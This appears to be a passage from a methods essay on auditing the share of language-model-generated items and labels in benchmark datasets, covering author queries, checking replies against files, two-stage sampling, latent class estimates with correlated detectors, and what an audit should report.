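The bias could also go the other way, because older datasets are more often human-made and their authors are harder to reach. In *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) made ten requests for data. Two of the email addresses no longer worked, three other authors didn't answer, four refused and one asked for more details. An auditor should record these outcomes separately, because a dead address doesn't suggest that an author is hiding something. Comparing the publication years of datasets with and without replies would show whether age explains much of the silence. The range of 55% to 67% doesn't depend on guesses about this bias, so it should be the main result.

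The estimated share depends on the 30 datasets coded "human". Suppose the auditor writes to the makers of those datasets, 12 reply, and one reports using a model that the paper didn't mention. The minimum rises to 56%. If the 18 who didn't reply used models at the same rate as the 12 who did, one or two more datasets contain machine-made content, and the range becomes about 58% to 70%. But one in 12 is a very rough estimate, compatible with true rates from almost 0% to 38%. An auditor who assumed nothing about those 18 datasets would have to raise the upper limit to 86%.

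False replies would also affect the range, mostly at the upper end. Few authors would claim to have used a model when they hadn't, so the 55% is fairly reliable. The 67% depends on three denials being true, and it would rise to 70% if all three were false.

### Checking replies against the record

The auditor can ask for the code and prompts used to make the dataset. Scripts in the dataset's repository often include the exact model version, and the repository's history shows the date of each change. If the author sends raw outputs, the auditor can pick 20 published items at random and look for them in those outputs. The items should match except for later edits.

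**Release dates.** If an author says GPT-4 wrote items in a file last changed in 2022, they have probably misremembered, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, though some researchers get early access to models. A denial that a model wrote any items or labels is easiest to believe for a dataset finished before June 2020, the month to which *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) dates GPT-3's release.

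Belz and colleagues found one reported total that didn't match the files they received. In another case, evaluators had supposedly done equal numbers of assessments, but the files showed very different numbers. If an author says that a model wrote 300 of 1,000 items, the auditor should count them in the data files.

Published statements about model use are also useful. *DARE-bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, discloses in an appendix that models helped filter data, rewrite questions and identify the targets of tasks. A reply that mentioned only help with polishing the paper would conflict with that. *AirQA* (2025), a set of questions about AI papers, says models served only as general-purpose writing aids. It rules out any part in research ideas, experiment design, data analysis or interpretation, but doesn't mention writing questions or answers. If an author replied in similar terms,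 the auditor should ask directly about items and labels.

A reply that agrees with a published statement adds little evidence when both come from the same people. *JETHICS* states in its datasheet, a standard form in which makers describe their own data, that its moral examples were "created via crowdsourcing". An email repeating this would confirm how the makers understand their dataset, but worker IDs, submission times and early drafts would be better evidence that people wrote the examples.

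When an author's reply contradicts a file, the auditor should send the author the file and ask again. If the author can't explain the difference, the auditor should give a prompt with matching outputs more weight than anyone's memory, and keep both the reply and the file on record.

### Memory, embarrassment and what the authors never knew

Wicherts and Bakker cite a survey in which two thirds of 192 Dutch research psychologists said that they didn't archive their data, and many of the others had saved the file only on their current computer. An author who no longer has the files may remember that a model helped but not how many items it wrote. The auditor should then ask for a range and carry it into the estimate.

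Embarrassment probably makes reported use too low. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but estimated that 90% of their peers did. Other students, asked to explain the gap, mostly cited shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. KQED, a public broadcaster, points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI.

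Researchers also appear to under-report their use of AI, at least in their manuscripts. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found explicit disclosures in only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023. The American Association for Cancer Research's journals require disclosure, but fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

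Researchers who disclose using models tend to mention the more acceptable uses. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that about 80% of disclosing authors mentioned proofreading or editing and 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of about 23 to 1. In a Springer Nature survey, 28% of researchers reported using models for editing and 8% for drafting, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Dataset makers may likewise be more willing to admit using models to correct grammar than to generate dilemmas. Mentioning in the email that many respected benchmarks openly use models may help. Computer scientists may be easier to ask, since Liao and colleagues found them more comfortable with disclosure than researchers in other fields.

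Some authors will give a wrong answer because they never knew whether their crowdworkers used a model. Asking the workers wouldn't have settled it. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, every Prolific participant denied using a model, including the few whose behaviour suggested they had, even though the question promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. For data collected since late 2022, the audit should record the answer "people wrote everything" as "the authors know of no model use".

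### Publishing replies or keeping them confidential

Benchmark users need to know where a benchmark's contents came from, and a published reply lets others check the auditor's work. If the reply isn't published, the information may never come out, because authors rarely correct their papers. *TACL*, a leading language-processing journal, told Reiter that it had published one correction to experimental results between 2013 and 2022. Private requests are also hard to enforce. In *Promised Data Unavailable?* (Nuijten), a psychologist describes nine months of unanswered emails about data that a paper's authors had promised in print to share. The journal that published the paper told her that it couldn't make them do so.

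Confidentiality should bring more and franker replies. Willingness to admit AI use depends on the audience, according to *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026). Some respondents would tell colleagues but not clients, and one would "probably be ashamed" to admit it at all. The person who answers may also be a former student with more to lose than the senior authors. Belz and colleagues did not name the papers in which they found errors, because they wanted to show that such errors occur rather than who made them.

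Reporting replies only as anonymous totals works for a study of how common a practice is, but a benchmark's users need to know about the dataset they are using. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small field, where a detail such as "GPT-3.5 wrote 820 dilemmas" identifies the dataset. A reasonable compromise is to ask permission to publish the facts (the model, the step, the number of items and labels, and any human check) and to keep the rest of the correspondence private. If an author refuses, the auditor can count the reply in the total without naming the dataset.

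Naming a dataset on weaker evidence can harm the people who made it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites research on detectors which found that even a low false positive rate would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. An audit of 45 datasets would make far fewer mistakes, but each would be about an identifiable team, so the makers should see their entry and have time to respond before publication. Auditors also shouldn't publish a list of authors who didn't reply, since readers might take silence for an admission. They can mark all unresolved datasets "not established", whether the author didn't reply, had lost the files or declined to have the answer published.

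## Combining the methods into one estimate

Each method misses some kinds of machine-made content, so most audits need more than one. The table compares the methods using the error rates, reply rates and costs from the earlier sections. The ratings in the last two columns are judgements.

| Method | What it can find | Main error | Main cost | Evidence about one dataset | Evidence about a collection |
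|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding papers | Disclosed machine-made items and labels | Papers omit or blur the source | About €150 a paper with two coders, €4 with a model | Strong if the paper names the model's part, weak if it credits people | Good for a minimum share |
| Text detectors | Machine-written items, disclosed or not | Short items, and human styles missing from the reference texts | 100 to 1,500 human reference items per length band | Weak | Fair for long items, uncertain for one or two sentences |
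| Word use and style | Machine-written items, disclosed or not | A wrong human baseline | Matched human and machine texts for each kind of item | Fair if the dataset is large and the share high | Fair if each kind of item has its own baseline |
| Label tests | Machine-made labels, disclosed or not | Honest annotators may match a model just as well | Individual votes, which some datasets lack | Weak | Weak |
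| Asking authors | Any use the authors know about | Most authors don't reply | Several rounds of email | Strong with prompts and raw outputs, fair without | Narrows the range |

Undisclosed machine-made labels are the hardest to find, because label tests can rarely distinguish them from careful human labels and few authors send enough material to show how the labels were made. An audit can correct its estimate of the share of machine-written items for undisclosed use, at least roughly, but its estimate for machine-made labels will usually be a minimum.

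### The two-stage design

An auditor with several hundred datasets can't afford to check them all carefully. The solution is to use a cheap method on every dataset and a careful one on a sample, which statisticians call double sampling:

1. Have a language model code every paper, and group the datasets by the result.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, including the datasets where the model found nothing.
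3. Have two people code the sampled papers and their data files, and email the authors if the source is still unclear. The coders shouldn't see the model's answers.
4. Weight the result for each group by the number of datasets in it.

Suppose the model marks $N_1$ datasets as containing machine-made content and leaves $N_0$ unmarked. If the hand checks find such content in a fraction $p_1$ of the marked sample and $p_0$ of the unmarked sample, then

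$$\text{share} = \frac{N_1\,p_1 + N_0\,p_0}{N_1 + N_0}$$

In a hypothetical audit of 400 datasets, the model marks 250 as containing machine-made content. Hand checks confirm this for 36 of 40 marked datasets and also find machine-made content in 6 of 40 unmarked ones. An estimated 225 marked datasets (250 × 36/40) and 22.5 unmarked ones (150 × 6/40) therefore contain such content, so the corrected share is (225 + 22.5)/400 = 61.9%.

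The model's own count, 250 of 400, gives almost the same share, 62.5%, but only because its errors happened to nearly cancel out. It wrongly marked about 25 datasets and missed about 22, which the auditor couldn't have known without the hand checks.

The standard error of the corrected share is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)}$$

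where $W_h$ is the fraction of all datasets that belong to group $h$ (0.625 and 0.375 here) and $n_h$ is the number checked by hand. The last factor is there because the auditor has already checked a good part of each group. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 68%.

If the auditor had skipped the model and hand-checked 80 datasets drawn at random, the margin would have been ±9.5 points instead of ±6.4. Matching ±6.4 would take about 142 hand checks. At the costs Kunilovskaya and colleagues reported, those checks would total roughly €21,000, compared with €13,600 for the two-stage design. The saving disappears for small collections, where two people can code everything.

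Some hand checks will end without an answer. Suppose five of the 40 unmarked datasets remain unresolved because their papers are vague and the authors don't reply. The machine-made share stays at 61.9% if those five are counted as human-made and rises to 66.6% if they are counted as machine-made. The audit should report both figures.

### Reusing the hand checks

The 90% and 15% from these hand checks may not hold for next year's datasets, because both figures depend on how common machine-made content is. In the example, the model finds 91% of the datasets with machine-made content (225 of 247.5) and wrongly marks 16% of the others (25 of 152.5). In a new collection with a true share of 20%, a model with the same two rates would mark 31% of the datasets. Applying the old 90% and 15% to that result would give a share of 38%, almost twice the true one.

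In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem for language models that grade other models' answers. They recommend estimating the sensitivity and false positive rate and then applying the correction described earlier for detectors, which gives the right 20% here. They show that, unlike several alternatives, this estimate stays unbiased under a shift between the hand-checked data and the new data. It still requires the two error rates to stay the same, so the auditor needs new hand checks if, for example, authors start to describe their use of models more clearly.

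For the same reason, auditors should estimate the error rates separately for each group they compare. Suppose the true share is 40% both before and after 2023, but the coding model finds 75% of the cases in the older papers and 95% in the newer ones. Even without false positives, the share would appear to rise from 30% to 38%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns against using one set of error rates for several models without a justification.

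Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social-science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Adding human labels to the model labels without a statistical correction produced false positives in 30–40% of cases where no effect existed, while 100 human labels alone produced them in about 10%. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. So the real share may have changed even if a corrected comparison finds no change over time.

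### When no method is a gold standard

The two-stage estimate treats the hand checks as correct, although they will miss anything the authors left out or didn't know. Medical researchers have a similar problem when no test for a disease is fully reliable. They often use *latent class models*, which use how often the tests agree to estimate both the share of people who are ill and the tests' error rates.

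For three detectors, let $x_j$ be 1 if detector $j$ flags a text and 0 if it doesn't. With $\pi$ for the machine-written share, $S_j$ for sensitivity and $F_j$ for the false positive rate, the formula in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) becomes

$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \pi\prod_{j=1}^{3} S_j^{x_j}(1-S_j)^{1-x_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{3} F_j^{x_j}(1-F_j)^{1-x_j}$$

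With three detectors, there are seven unknowns, which are the share of machine-written texts and two error rates per detector. Three detectors can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the unknowns. Two detectors are enough if the auditor has two groups of texts with different shares and each detector has the same error rates in both groups. The six unknowns are then the two shares and four error rates, and each group provides three independent numbers.

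Hui and Walter introduced the standard version in 1980. It assumes that the tests err independently (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025, *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*). Among human-written texts, one detector's verdict must not help predict the other's, and the same must hold among machine-written texts.

Two detectors trained on similar data break this assumption because they learn similar patterns. Both may wrongly flag text by the same formal human writer, and both may miss text from a model that neither was trained on. The latent class model treats their agreement as evidence that both are right. The next table shows the effect for two invented detectors that each find 60% of machine texts and wrongly flag 10% of human ones. In the column for partly shared errors, if one detector misses a machine text, the other misses it 70%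 of the time instead of 40%. If one wrongly flags a human text, the other does so 55% of the time instead of 10%.

| | True value | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, partly shared errors | Estimate, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 81% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Machine-written share, group 1 | 70% | 70% | 53% | 45% |
| Machine-written share, group 2 | 20% | 20% | 21% | 20% |

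When the two detectors make identical errors, their results always match, so the latent class model estimates that both have zero error and returns the uncorrected flagged rate. The estimate for group 2 is right only because misses and false positives happen to cancel out.

Tests on other kinds of data suggest that the error rates are harder to recover than the share. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the method to two classifiers that predict from census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the two groups. The 95% interval for the share of high earners contained the true value for men and missed it by 0.007 for women. But none of the intervals for the four error rates contained the true value, although the two classifiers used different columns.

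In Cerullo and colleagues' simulations, the standard version did badly in most cases where the tests' errors were correlated. A version that also estimates these correlations did best overall, while a simpler extension was sometimes worse than ignoring them. The correlations mattered less when the tests had high sensitivity. Estimating them takes a lot of data, so this approach is more realistic for thousands of items than for a few dozen datasets.

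Auditors can make latent class estimates more reliable by choosing detectors that work differently and adding texts of known origin. Visokay and colleagues did both in their study of web pages. They combined Binoculars with the open Pangram model and left out the commercial Pangram 4 because its errors were too similar to the open model's. They used pages from before 2022 to inform their estimates of false positives and four benchmarks to inform their estimates of sensitivity. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

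Texts known to be machine-written matter as much as texts known to be human-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* does not report what share of machine-written text its method missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used a model.

The methods in a latent class model must also measure the same thing. Coders who read papers usually record whether a language model had any part in making a dataset, while a detector scores the wording of single items. If we treat these as two tests for one condition, we count a difference in definition as an error. The errors of the two methods may not be independent either, since machine-written items that people revised heavily are harder to detect and perhaps less likely to be disclosed.

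### When the methods disagree

Suppose a paper credits crowdworkers with writing 2,000 dilemmas, and a detector flags 60% of them. There are several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|
| The threshold doesn't suit these items | Score human-written items of the same kind and length |
| The items are famous or widely copied | Search for them in older datasets and forums |
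| The writers have a formulaic style | Score earlier work by the same people |
| A model translated or polished human drafts | Ask for the drafts and compare them |
| Some workers used a chatbot | Break down the scores by worker and date |
| The items come from a machine-written dataset | Match them against possible parent datasets |
| The makers used a model and didn't mention it | Search the files for prompts, then ask the makers |

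The threshold is the first thing to check because it can greatly change the false positive rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists false positive rates for Fast-DetectGPT on the human texts in RAID of 47% at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. Style is also a common cause of false positives. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research that found many in the literature reviews of academic papers, presumably because people write them in a formal and formulaic way. Short vignettes written from one template could be misclassified for the same reason.

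A rough calculation shows why a high score alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose 10% of the datasets credited to people contain undisclosed machine text, and that a detector gives a result this high for 80% of those datasets and for 10% of the rest. The chance that this dataset contains machine text is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = 47\%$$

A second high result would raise the chance to 88% if it came from a method with the same error rates but independent errors. If it came from a near-copy of the first detector, the chance would stay at 47%.

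For the same reason, auditors shouldn't combine detectors by majority vote. Several poor detectors with the same weakness, like those that flagged nearly every human-written manuscript in the test by Park and colleagues, could outvote a good one.

The opposite disagreement is easier to resolve. If the makers say a model wrote the items but the detector flags few of them, the detector has probably missed them, and the items can help measure its sensitivity. If the checks don't explain a disagreement, the dataset should stay unresolved and count only towards the upper end of the range.

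### What an audit should report

Readers need to know what an audit counted, how often its methods were wrong, and which uncertainties its interval covers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting whether a result is corrected, how many hand-labelled examples the correction used, and the error rates with their own intervals. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for reporting the exact version, prompts, decision rules, settings and validation procedure for models used as annotators. The table combines these recommendations with what this kind of audit needs and applies them to the survey by Clausen and colleagues.

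| What to report | Clausen and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|
| Where the auditors searched, with which terms, and what they excluded | Gives the scope and exclusions, but no search terms |
| The unit of the count and the definition of "machine-made" | Counts datasets, records items and labels separately, and defines synthetic data as generated by language models |
| How many datasets have no clear source | Marks one, BiGGen Bench |
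| Who coded the papers and how often they agreed | Not given |
| Versions, prompts and thresholds of any tools | Mentions no tools |
| Error rates, and the hand checks behind them | Not given |
| The raw share, the corrected share and what the interval covers | Gives no share, though readers can calculate one |
| Any search for undisclosed use, including replies from authors | Mentions none |
| An entry for each dataset, with the supporting passage | Gives an entry for each dataset, but no passages |

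Clausen and colleagues wanted to review where moral datasets get their material, not to estimate a share, so some of these gaps are understandable. The 53% calculated earlier from their entries is fairly good evidence of how the makers of these 45 datasets describe their data. As a description of those 45, the figure needs no sampling interval because nobody sampled them from a longer list, but each misread paper would change it by 2.2 percentage points.

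The figure is much weaker as an estimate for moral benchmarks in general. Without the search terms, readers can't tell why a dataset such as *Right vs. Right* is missing or how many others the search overlooked. The survey's great strength is publishing an entry for every dataset. Another team could have two people recode all 45 papers, then write to the makers of the 21 datasets with no recorded machine-made content.
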